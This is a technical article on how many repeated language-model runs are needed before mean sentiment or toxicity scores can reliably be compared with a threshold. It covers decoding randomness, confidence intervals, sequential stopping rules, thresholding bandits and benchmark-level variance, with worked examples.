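# Averaging Language Model Sentiment and Toxicity Scores over Repeated Runs: Variance, Thresholds and Reliability

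## How a sampled output becomes a score and a flag

A language model is a program that continues a text. In ordinary use it picks each next word partly at random, so asking it the same question twice usually produces two different answers. An evaluator therefore learns little from one answer about whether the model tends to respond to that question in a hostile or gloomy way. Evaluators usually collect several answers, use a tool to give each one a numerical score, average the scores and compare the average with a cut-off. Two common scores are sentiment, which measures how positive or negative the wording is, and toxicity, which estimates how likely readers are to find the text rude or abusive.

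A *run* is one independent answer from the same model, prompt and settings. The *scorer* is the tool that gives each answer a score. The *per-prompt mean* is the average score over the runs of one prompt, and the *true per-prompt mean* is the value that average would reach with unlimited runs. The *threshold* is the score at which a text or a mean changes category, e.g. from positive to negative. A *flag* is the decision that a text or a mean lies on the unwanted side of the threshold.

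Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) carried out nearly all of this procedure on a large scale in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a prompt about a friend who is a baker, generated 1,000 continuations, and scored each with Google's sentiment service. Then they did the same with "accountant" in place of "baker". The baker continuations were scored as more positive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of scores were 0.13 apart by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other. A gap of that size is hard to detect from one continuation of each prompt.

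If LM(x) is the random text that the model produces for prompt x, and f is the scorer, then the score S(x) = f(LM(x)) is also random. A single run is one draw from the distribution of S(x). The true per-prompt mean is the expected value of S(x), and the mean of five or fifty runs is an estimate of it.

### Why one prompt gives many texts

The randomness enters one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

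P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each word the model samples becomes part of the context for the next, so one different word near the start can change the rest of an answer from praise to complaint.

The rule for picking is the decoding method, and Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, describe the common ones. Temperature, written t, controls how random the pick is. The model first gives each token i a raw score uᵢ, and the software converts these into probabilities by

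pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and samples from that set. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, and users normally request it by setting the temperature to zero.

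This invented example shows how these settings affect a sentiment score. A model answers "How was the service?" with one word, and assigns raw scores of 2 to "excellent", 1 to "fine" and 0 to "awful". A sentiment scorer rates the three words +0.8, +0.2 and −0.8.

| Setting | "excellent" | "fine" | "awful" | True mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | +0.32 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | +0.51 |
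| Temperature 1, nucleus p = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | +0.64 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | +0.70 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.80 |

At temperature 1, the first two words together hold 0.91 of the probability, so nucleus sampling at 0.9 drops "awful". The true mean ranges from +0.32 to +0.80 for the same model and prompt, depending on the decoding settings. A per-prompt mean therefore describes a prompt under particular decoding settings, and two evaluators using different settings can get different means without either making a mistake.

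Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, in principle returns the same text every time, but that text need not resemble what the model usually produces when sampled. (In practice the text may vary, which is the subject of *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, a 2024 paper.) *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2-7B-Instruct correctly solved a question about karate classes under greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. An evaluator who saw only the greedy answer would have recorded a success on a question the model usually gets wrong at the sampling settings.

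Greedy decoding also has practical obstacles. Holtzman and colleagues found that methods that search for highly probable text tend to produce bland or endlessly repetitive passages in open-ended writing. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) notes that model makers now supply recommended sampling settings and commonly discourage greedy decoding. On some current models, users cannot choose it at all. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings from a request unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, and that code that sets them can fail in the same way on Claude Haiku 5.5. For models like these, repeated runs are the only way to estimate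 the per-prompt mean.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how often sampling changes whether an answer is correct, not just its wording. It used 1,001 law questions and five set-ups of the model Qwen3-8B, sampling ten answers for each pair of question and set-up at temperature 1.0. The model gave different valid answers in 24.4% of the pairs and moved between correct and incorrect in 11.6%. One run would therefore have given the same verdict as ten for most pairs, but might not have for roughly one in nine. Sentiment and toxicity scores of free-form text probably vary more, since free-form answers can differ in far more ways. Song and colleagues found the most stable results on benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers.

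### From text to number

Scorers come in three kinds. The simplest uses a word list. Huang and colleagues used a scorer of this kind that counts the positive opinion words p and the negative opinion words n in a text and returns p / (p + n), or 0.5 if it finds neither. A text with three positive words and one negative word scores 0.75. Anyone can check the score by hand, and the same text always gets the same score, but the method ignores how the words fit together.

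A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model used to analyse text rather than converse, on labelled sentences from film reviews. It reached 92.7% accuracy on held-out sentences, against 69.6% for the word list. The difference was smaller on 100 sentences generated by their own language model. There, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.79 for the BERT classifier, 0.75 for Google's service and 0.67 for the word list. They kept the word list despite its lower scores because a trained classifier can absorb prejudices about the countries and occupations under study, and a list of opinion words is less prone to that.

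The best-known trained classifier for toxicity is Perspective, from Google's unit Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to score new runs with Perspective to compare them with old ones.

The third kind of scorer is a second language model, often called a judge. The evaluator shows it the text, describes what to look for and asks for a rating. A judge can use context and follow instructions that no word list could express. Its rating is also generated text, so it can add to the variance.

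Sentiment scales differ. Tools such as VADER, a popular word-list program, commonly score text from −1 (entirely negative) to +1 (entirely positive), with zero as the natural threshold. Huang and colleagues score sentiment from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. The formula 2s − 1 converts a score s on their scale to the other one, so 0.75 becomes +0.5. No flag changes as long as the evaluator converts the threshold too.

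Toxicity scores usually run from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. Discourse, which makes forum software that can send posts to Perspective, describes the score as a confidence level. A score of 0.9 therefore means that the classifier is nearly sure the text is toxic, not that the text is extremely toxic. If a draft post's score exceeds the threshold, the forum software asks the writer whether they want to publish it. The forum software flags a single text this way, while an evaluator of a language model compares a mean score with the threshold.

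### Two sources of variation

With a word list or a fixed classifier, all the variation between runs comes from the generated texts. A judge may add a second source of variation, because it can rate the same text differently on different occasions. The score of one run is then the sum of the true per-prompt mean, a deviation due to the text the model happened to write, and a deviation due to the rating the judge happened to give.

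An evaluator can separate variation in the scorer from variation in the outputs by scoring the same text more than once. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images as well as text, had its judge score identical outputs three times and found a very small standard deviation for most models. This supports using the judge to compare models, which was the purpose of the check. It is weaker evidence that the judge scores any one text consistently, because changes in individual ratings can cancel out in an average over many dialogues.

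Rating fifty new answers once each averages out both the variation between answers and the variation in the judge's ratings. Rating one answer fifty times gives a precise score for that answer but no information about what else the model might have written, and is mainly useful for measuring how much of the variation comes from the judge.

### Five runs of one prompt

For example, an evaluator might run a prompt five times and get sentiment scores of +0.6, −0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and +0.3. The per-prompt mean is +0.08, which is above the threshold of zero, so the prompt passes.

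Two of the five scores are below zero, so whether a single-run test flagged the prompt as negative would have depended on which run it used.

The standard deviation measures how widely the runs scatter. The deviations from the mean are +0.52, −0.48, +0.02, −0.28 and +0.22. Their squares add up to 0.628. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives an estimated within-prompt variance of 0.157, and the square root of that is about 0.40. (Dividing by four instead of five corrects for the fact that the scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true one.)

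The standard error, which people often confuse with the standard deviation, is the typical distance of the estimated mean from the true mean. For n independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by √n, which here is 0.40 / √5, or about 0.18. More runs shrink the standard error, but the standard deviation stays near 0.40 because the model's answers remain just as varied.

A mean of +0.08 with a standard error of 0.18 is less than half a standard error above the threshold. If the true mean were −0.10, an estimate of +0.08 would be only one standard error off, which is not unusual. Without the first run, the mean would be −0.05 and the prompt would be flagged. The best estimate from the five runs is slightly positive, but the true mean could still be negative.

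### What the example leaves open

The number of runs needed to tell whether a prompt's true mean score is above or below the threshold depends on how much the scores vary between runs and on how far the mean is from the threshold (the margin). Practice varies widely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends 4, 8 or 16 samples per example instead of one. The quantum field theory evaluation used 100 attempts per problem. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 samples for each combination of ten sentence templates and 29 occupations, or 290,000 texts for occupations alone.

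The flag also depends on the choice of summary statistic and threshold. The mean of the five runs is positive, but 40% of them are negative and the worst scores −0.4. An operator worried about general tone would look at the mean, while one worried about occasional nasty answers would look at the share of negative runs or the worst score. Raising the threshold from zero to +0.1 would also flag the prompt on the same data.

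Finally, averaging cannot remove some errors, however many runs are included. If a scorer reads sarcasm as praise, a thousand sarcastic answers produce a precise mean that is too high. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) reports that average scores varied little when generation was repeated with five random seeds, with standard deviations between 0.012 and 0.044, but using a second judge reversed the order of two of the models.

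## How many runs one prompt needs before its mean can be trusted

An evaluator who flags prompts by their average score wants each average to fall on the same side of the threshold as that prompt's true mean. A formula gives the required number of runs in terms of the margin, Δ, and the standard deviation between runs, σ.

### The chance of landing on the wrong side

Suppose that a prompt's true mean lies above the threshold by Δ. The average of n independent runs scatters around the true mean with a standard error of σ/√n. By the central limit theorem, such an average follows a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution once n is large enough, whatever the distribution of the single scores. The average ends up below the threshold if it falls short of the true mean by more than Δ, which is Δ√n/σ standard errors. The probability of this is

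P(wrong side) ≈ Φ(−Δ√n/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The same formula holds for a true mean below the threshold.

To keep the probability at a chosen level, the evaluator looks up the matching value of z (1.645 for 5%), sets Δ√n/σ equal to it and solves for n:

n ≈ (zσ/Δ)²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula divides by the margin squared. With σ = 0.5 on a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the chance that the mean lands on the wrong side of the threshold is as follows.

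| True margin | 1 run | 5 runs | 25 runs | 100 runs | Runs needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46% | 41% | 31% | 16% | 271 |
| 0.10 | 42% | 33% | 16% | 2% | 68 |
| 0.30 | 27% | 9% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 8 |

Eight runs are enough at a margin of 0.30, but at 0.05, five runs are hardly better than one, and even a hundred give the wrong flag about one time in six.

The formula also gives the smallest margin for which a given number of runs is enough. With σ = 0.5 and a 5% risk of error, that margin is about 0.37 for five runs, 0.16 for 25 runs, and 0.08 for 100 runs.

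The evaluator does not know the margin in practice, and estimating it from the first few runs does not help much. The five sentiment scores in the previous section had a mean of +0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.40. If the true margin were also 0.08, the prompt would need 68 runs. But the standard error of that mean was 0.18, so the true margin could easily be 0.01, and then the prompt would need more than 4,000. It is safer to choose the smallest margin that matters before starting and plan the number of runs around it.

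### Choosing a side and demonstrating it

With 271 runs at a margin of 0.05, the average falls on the correct side of the threshold 95% of the time. This assumes the evaluator always gives a verdict, however close the average is to the threshold. To show that the true mean is above zero, the evaluator needs a stricter rule, such as claiming so only if the average is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. A prompt whose true mean is exactly zero would then be called positive only 5% of the time.

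Under this stricter rule, 271 runs are too few. The average has to reach 0.05 to clear the bar, and 0.05 is also the true mean, so it clears the bar only half the time. Raising that to 80% (the "power" of the test) means adding a second z value, 0.84:

n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) × σ/Δ)² ≈ 620

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula of this type for comparing two models over many questions. The formula is two-sided, which means it limits false claims in either direction, so it uses 1.96 instead of 1.645. For one prompt and a fixed threshold, it gives about 785 runs. For a margin of 0.30, the one-sided version gives 18 runs and the two-sided version gives 22.

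### Two prompts with the same mean

Two prompts with the same true mean sentiment can need very different numbers of runs. Suppose the mean is +0.02 for both. The first prompt always gets bland answers that score close to the mean (σ = 0.05). The second is equally likely to get a delighted answer that scores +0.90 or a scathing one that scores −0.86 (σ = 0.88). For a 5% risk of a wrong flag, the first needs about 17 runs and the second about 5,200.

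The divided prompt is even less predictable than the formula implies. With any odd number of runs up to 43, the sign of the average depends only on whether most answers are delighted or scathing, so the chance of a wrong flag is exactly 50%, the same as with a single run.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce σ unless the evaluator is studying the lower temperature itself. A lower temperature usually does reduce σ because the answers are less random, but it also changes the model's behaviour and can bias the estimate, as greedy decoding did in the previous section's one-word restaurant example.

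### A bound that does not assume a bell curve

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives a guarantee for any distribution of scores, provided that the scores stay within known limits and the runs are independent. For scores between −1 and +1,

P(wrong side) ≤ exp(−nΔ²/2)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = 2 ln(20)/Δ². This is about 2,400 runs at a margin of 0.05 and 67 at a margin of 0.30, compared with 271 and 8 under the normal approximation.

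Most of the difference comes from σ. Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for the most variable scores possible, an even split between −1 and +1, for which σ = 1. This requires four times as many runs as σ = 0.5. The remaining factor of about 2.2 is slack in the inequality. For toxicity scores, whose range is half as wide, the bound becomes exp(−2nΔ²), and a margin of 0.05 requires about 600 runs.

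Because the inequality doesn't depend on the actual variance, it gives about 15,000 runs for both prompts with a mean of +0.02. That is roughly three times as many as the divided prompt needs and nearly 900 times as many as the bland one needs. The bound is useful mainly as a ceiling when only the range of the scores is known.

Methods that don't assume a normal distribution still need independent runs, because a hundred copies of one cached answer contain no more information than a single run. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, warns that shared caches, deterministic decoding and extremely low temperatures can make generations depend on one another.

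### Few runs, lopsided scores and rates

The normal approximation is least reliable with few runs and lopsided scores, which are common when a model's answers are usually polite and occasionally nasty. Suppose 95% of a prompt's answers score +0.04 and 5% score −1. The true mean is −0.012, so the prompt belongs on the negative side of the threshold. With five runs, there is a 77% chance that every answer scores +0.04 and the average falls on the wrong side, whereas the normal approximation puts the chance of a wrong flag at 45%. When all five scores match, the estimated standard deviation is also zero, so the wrong result looks perfectly precise.

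The same problem affects rates. An evaluator may record only whether each run is toxic and estimate the share of toxic runs. The textbook interval for a rate p̂ from n runs, often called the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If no run is toxic, the interval has zero width. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known success rates. Each evaluation had 3, 10, 30 or 100 right-or-wrong results. Even with 100 results, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

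They recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on strategic reasoning, also uses for rates near 0 or 1. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) writes it as

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This pulls the centre of the interval towards one half and keeps some width even when p̂ is 0 or 1. A second replacement is a Bayesian interval. The evaluator starts by treating every true rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, updates on S toxic runs out of n, and reads the interval off the resulting Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution. A third option, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

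Here is how the four 95% intervals for the true toxic rate compare.

| Interval | 0 of 5 runs toxic | 0 of 30 runs toxic | 3 of 30 runs toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | −0.7% to 20.7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 43% | 0% to 11.4% | 3.5% to 25.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 52% | 0% to 11.6% | 2.1% to 26.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform start | 0.4% to 46% | 0.1% to 11.2% | 3.6% to 25.8% |

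Five clean runs on a prompt are compatible with a model that gives a toxic answer to it 40% of the time. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which tested how chatbots intervene to protect people, ran each condition 30 times and reports Wilson intervals. When a behaviour never occurred in 30 runs, the interval's upper limit is 11.4%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes Agresti and Coull's shortcut for calculating an interval by hand, which adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the textbook formula.

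*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) has the most detailed comparison for averages of scores rather than rates. It introduces evalstats, a free Python package that chooses an interval based on the type and amount of data. Arawjo simulated samples of 15 to 100 scores from many distributions, including some with many zeros or two separate clusters. These are some of the results for nominal 95% intervals.

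| Type of score | Interval | Coverage at n = 15 | Coverage at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Wald | 69% | 91% |
| Yes or no | Wilson | 96% | 95% |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Ordinary t-interval | 88% | 94% |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Bootstrap | 86% | 94% |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Logit-t | 95% | 95% |

The ordinary t-interval widens the normal interval to allow for a σ estimated from few scores. The logit-t interval does the same on a transformed scale with no upper or lower limit. It works for a sentiment score s after conversion to (s + 1)/2. The bootstrap resamples the observed scores many times to estimate how much their average varies, but it cannot produce a rare bad answer that never appeared in the data. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 observations.

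Both sets of simulations concern test questions with one result each. The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one prompt, where it is more plausible that all results come from a single distribution because the prompt and settings do not change. The Wald interval performs worse in Arawjo's simulations than in those of Bowyer and colleagues, partly because Arawjo tested many rates close to 0 and 1, while Bowyer and colleagues drew rates evenly from the whole range. Toxicity rates are often close to zero, so Arawjo's figures are probably the better guide for them.

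Later work has mostly accepted Bowyer and colleagues' warning about using the central limit theorem on small datasets, but differs on how widely the warning applies and which alternatives are best. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the theorem works when its assumptions hold. They argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many results are enough, and that the safer intervals are just as easy to compute. They deliberately set no cut-off, though their title mentions "a few hundred" data points. A review, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), summarises the problem as one of datasets with at most 100 points. Arawjo prefers a different method for comparing two models on the same yes-or-no questions, but this does not affect the flag for a single prompt.

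The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations. Under that rule, the common practice of averaging five runs would produce only an average.

### Why stopping at the first clear result is misleading

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true mean when the number of runs is fixed in advance. Because the margin is unknown, an evaluator might reasonably add runs one at a time instead, recompute the interval after each, and stop as soon as it excludes the threshold. This would settle clear cases quickly and give close ones more runs, but each check adds another chance of a false result, and the evaluator stops at the first one.

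Repeated checks greatly increase the chance of a false result. If scores are normally distributed with a known σ and the true mean is exactly on the threshold, a single check wrongly excludes the threshold 5% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong exclusion rises to 19% with ten equally spaced checks and 37% with a hundred. If there is no limit on the number of runs, a wrong exclusion is certain to happen eventually. If the true mean were just above the threshold, about half of these false results would put the prompt on the wrong side, so the chance of that error would be about 19% with a hundred checks, compared with 2.5% with one.

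Abraham Wald worked out a valid way to stop early in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator first names two cases to tell apart, such as a true mean 0.05 above the threshold and one 0.05 below it. After each run, the evaluator calculates how much more probable the scores so far are in one case than in the other, and stops when the ratio reaches 19 to 1 in either direction, which keeps the error rate at about 5%. For normal scores with a known σ, this becomes simple bookkeeping. The evaluator keeps a running total of each score minus the threshold, and stops when the total reaches

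±σ² ln(19) / (2Δ)

With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.05, the limits are about +7.4 and −7.4. If the true margin is 0.05, the total reaches a limit after about 133 runs on average, half of the 271 that a fixed plan needs for the same error rate. If the true margin is 0.30, it takes about 25 runs. The test's weakness is that the evaluator has to choose Δ and σ beforehand. A prompt exactly on the threshold also gets a verdict, after about 217 runs on average, but the two possible verdicts are equally likely.

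### Intervals that stay valid at every check

With a confidence sequence, the evaluator doesn't need to choose Δ beforehand. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value with a set probability, such as 95%. The evaluator can check after every run and stop once the threshold falls outside the interval, because the guarantee covers every possible stopping point.

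One way to build such a sequence is through betting. *AdapBench* (2026), a tool that tests whether software has become slower, uses this method. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out a true mean sentiment of zero or below. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each run by 1 + λs, where s is the score and λ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. If the true mean is zero or below, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A stake that reaches 20 after any number of runs is therefore evidence at the 5% level that the true mean is positive.

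Take the five scores from the previous section, +0.6, −0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and +0.3, with λ = 0.5. The stake becomes

1.3 × 0.8 × 1.05 × 0.9 × 1.15 ≈ 1.13

which is nowhere near 20. With σ = 0.5 and a true mean of +0.05, the best choice of λ is about 0.2, and the stake then needs around 600 runs to reach 20. To get a full interval, *AdapBench* places bets against a whole grid of possible means and keeps those that the bets have not yet ruled out.

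*CITE* (2026) presents a method that certifies an answer by sampling the same question repeatedly, with a stopping rule that adapts to the data. The number of samples it needs can vary widely. On one question set, with the model Qwen3-30B, it certified at least 98% of cases after an average of about 12 samples. In a harder simulated setting, it had certified only 54% of cases by 256 samples and 93% by 512. Some methods with a fixed sample size certified slightly more, but they lose their guarantee if the evaluator stops early.

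The warning about repeated checks applies only partly to Bayesian intervals. Given a prior belief about the true mean, the interval does not depend on why the evaluator stopped collecting scores. But it does not control how often a prompt with a particular true mean gets the wrong flag, and that error rate is what matters to someone who publishes a list of flagged prompts.

### Stopping at a set precision

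Some recent tools stop adding runs when the interval is narrow enough, regardless of where the threshold lies. One is SafeLLM4SE, a method and software package for testing AI systems that write code. The user sets a minimum number of runs, a maximum interval width and a token budget. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) demonstrates the method on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, with a minimum of 30 runs of the whole benchmark and a target width of 0.01. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's success rate had a standard deviation of 0.011 between runs, and testing stopped at the minimum. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had a standard deviation of 0.020 and needed 67 runs. The usual formula for an interval of that width gives 19 runs for Gemini and 64 for Qwen, so the minimum determined Gemini's count and the variance determined Qwen's.

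Ortin used bootstrap intervals for both models, although Arawjo advises against them at these sample sizes. This choice hardly affects the comparison, since the models were 11 percentage points apart and every Gemini run did better than every Qwen run. It could matter for a prompt whose mean is close to a threshold.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a similar tool from the UK AI Security Institute that uses Bayesian intervals. In nine tests of about 200 items with ten repetitions each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials. The resulting scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

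Aiming for a precise mean is sensible when reporting the average itself, but it uses more runs than necessary when deciding whether to flag a prompt. With σ = 0.5, an interval of ±0.05 takes about 384 runs for every prompt, even those far from the threshold. If a prompt's true mean is 0.60 away from the threshold, two runs would usually classify it correctly.

Stopping once the interval is narrow enough can also end sampling too early when bad answers are rare. A Wilson interval for a toxic rate is narrower than 0.10 after 35 runs with no toxic answers, but reaching that width takes about 380 runs when the rate is near 50%. If 2% of answers are toxic, 35 runs contain no toxic answer about half the time. When the estimated rate is below 1%, Pilditch's optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so sampling continues for longer.

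### The undecided verdict

None of these methods can classify a prompt whose true mean lies on the threshold or extremely close to it. The correct result for such a prompt when the budget runs out is "undecided", which is one of three possible verdicts in Mohandas. The user sets a maximum acceptable rate of bad answers for a prompt, and the software draws answers one at a time. It declares the prompt feasible if the whole interval lies below the limit, infeasible if the whole interval lies above it, and undecided if the budget runs out first. The number of runs needed again grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is now the distance between the true rate and the limit.

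For sentiment, the three verdicts would be positive, negative and undecided. The five scores with a mean of +0.08 have a t-interval from about −0.41 to +0.57, so that prompt is undecided, even though a simple average would pass it. If an evaluator reports undecided prompts separately, readers can see how many flags have firm support. Forcing a verdict on those prompts adds flags that another five runs might well reverse.

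### Spending more runs on close cases

When a test has many prompts and a fixed total number of runs, dividing the runs equally is inefficient, because prompts whose means are far from the threshold get more runs than they need while those close to it get too few. Mathematicians study this as the thresholding bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each prompt is a machine, each run is a pull of its arm, and the aim is to find all the machines whose average payout exceeds a threshold. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare it to an exam, where everyone above the pass mark passes, rather than a contest for the top places.

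One measure of the difficulty of a set of prompts is the sum of 1/Δ² over the set, where Δ is each prompt's margin. For three prompts with margins of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05, the terms are 4, 100 and 400. A near-optimal plan divides the runs in proportion to these terms, so the prompt with the smallest margin gets 79% of them and the prompt with the largest gets less than 1%.

Since nobody knows the margins in advance, their algorithm, called APT, estimates them along the way. It runs every prompt once. After that, it always gives the next run to the prompt with the smallest value of

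√T × (|estimated mean − threshold| + ε)

where T is the number of runs the prompt has had so far and ε is a tolerance. Suppose three prompts have had ten runs each, with averages of +0.50, +0.10 and −0.05, a threshold of zero and ε = 0.02. Their values are 1.64, 0.38 and 0.22, so the prompt at −0.05 gets the next run. If its average stayed the same, it would keep getting runs until it had 30, and then the prompt at +0.10 would have its turn.

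The tolerance ε keeps the algorithm from using almost all its runs on a prompt whose mean is at the threshold, because misclassifying a prompt within ε of the threshold does not count as an error. APT still classifies every prompt as above or below the threshold, so an evaluator who wants an undecided category has to add one, for instance by combining APT with a confidence sequence.

Locatelli and colleagues prove that the chance of any mistake shrinks exponentially as the budget grows, and that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. The result supports the way APT divides runs between prompts, but the constants in the proof are too loose for choosing the size of the budget. For the three example prompts with ε = 0, the proof guarantees an error rate below 5% only after about 340,000 runs in total, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives about 2,400 for just the prompt closest to the threshold.

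Their measure of success is also strict, since one wrong flag among a thousand prompts counts as a complete failure. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, instead minimise the expected number of wrong flags, which is closer to what an evaluator with many prompts usually wants.

APT also does not account for differences in variance between prompts. The bland prompt and the divided prompt both have a true mean of +0.02, so once APT had estimated their means well, it would give them about the same number of runs, although the divided one needs about 300 times as many. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing each prompt's distance from the threshold by the estimated standard deviation of its scores. That estimate needs a reasonable number of initial runs, because a prompt with rare nasty answers can look steady at first.

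## How run-to-run noise affects benchmark averages and counts of flagged prompts

A benchmark usually contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, and its publisher reports the average score, the number of flagged prompts, or both. Noise between runs mostly cancels out in the average, because some prompts score too high by chance and others too low, but it does not cancel out in the count. In the main example below, five runs per prompt give an accurate average but a count that is nine times too high.

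### The variance of a benchmark mean

Suppose a benchmark has N prompts and the evaluator runs each one K times. Miller treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger set that the benchmark could have contained. The benchmark mean then varies for two reasons: another sample would contain other prompts, and another set of runs would contain other answers. If τ² is the between-prompt variance and σ² is the average within-prompt variance, then

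variance of the benchmark mean = (τ² + σ²/K) / N

More prompts shrink both terms, while more runs shrink only the second.

In Miller's worked example, a model gets each question right or wrong, and the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-prompt variance is then 1/12. A question with success rate p has a within-prompt variance of p(1 − p), which averages 1/6 over the questions.

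| Runs per question | Variance of the mean, times N | Reduction from one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | none |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 2/3 |

Adding a second run gives half of the variance reduction that repeated runs can provide here. Once σ²/K is small compared with τ², further runs make almost no difference, and only more questions help.

The correct way to compute the standard error is to average the runs of each prompt first and then use the N per-prompt means. A common mistake is to treat all NK scores as independent observations, even though runs of the same prompt share its difficulty. In Miller's example, with 100 prompts and 100 runs of each, this mistake gives a standard error of 0.005 instead of 0.029. Adding runs would keep pushing the mistaken figure towards zero, but more runs on the same 100 prompts cannot remove the uncertainty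 about how the model does on others.

Some evaluators care only about the prompts they test, such as a company's list of customer questions. Then τ² drops out, and the variance of the mean is σ²/(NK). In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) checked the pooled calculation against both aims. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions. For most models, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. It was also about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems themselves, because it counted lasting differences in difficulty as noise.

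### A precise average with unreliable flags

Suppose 1,000 prompts have true mean sentiment scores that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each prompt's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The true mean is negative for 23 of the prompts. An evaluator who flags every prompt whose average score is below a threshold of zero can expect these results.

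| Runs per prompt | Standard error of the benchmark mean | Prompts flagged | Flagged prompts whose true mean is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 347 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 207 | 13 |
| 25 | 0.004 | 79 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 37 | 17 |
| Unlimited | 0.003 | 23 | 23 |

Five runs per prompt are enough to estimate the benchmark mean to about ±0.015, which is precise enough for most purposes. But flagging prompts based on the same 5,000 scores produces 207 flags, of which 194 are wrong, and misses ten of the 23 prompts that should be flagged. Even with 100 runs per prompt, more than half of the flags are wrong.

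The contrast also appears in real safety data. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language-model judges repeatedly rate 141 answers to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Variation between repeated ratings was a large part of the uncertainty about any one answer but less than 0.5% of the variance of the average, because averaging over more answers, judges and repetitions reduces it. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of that variance.

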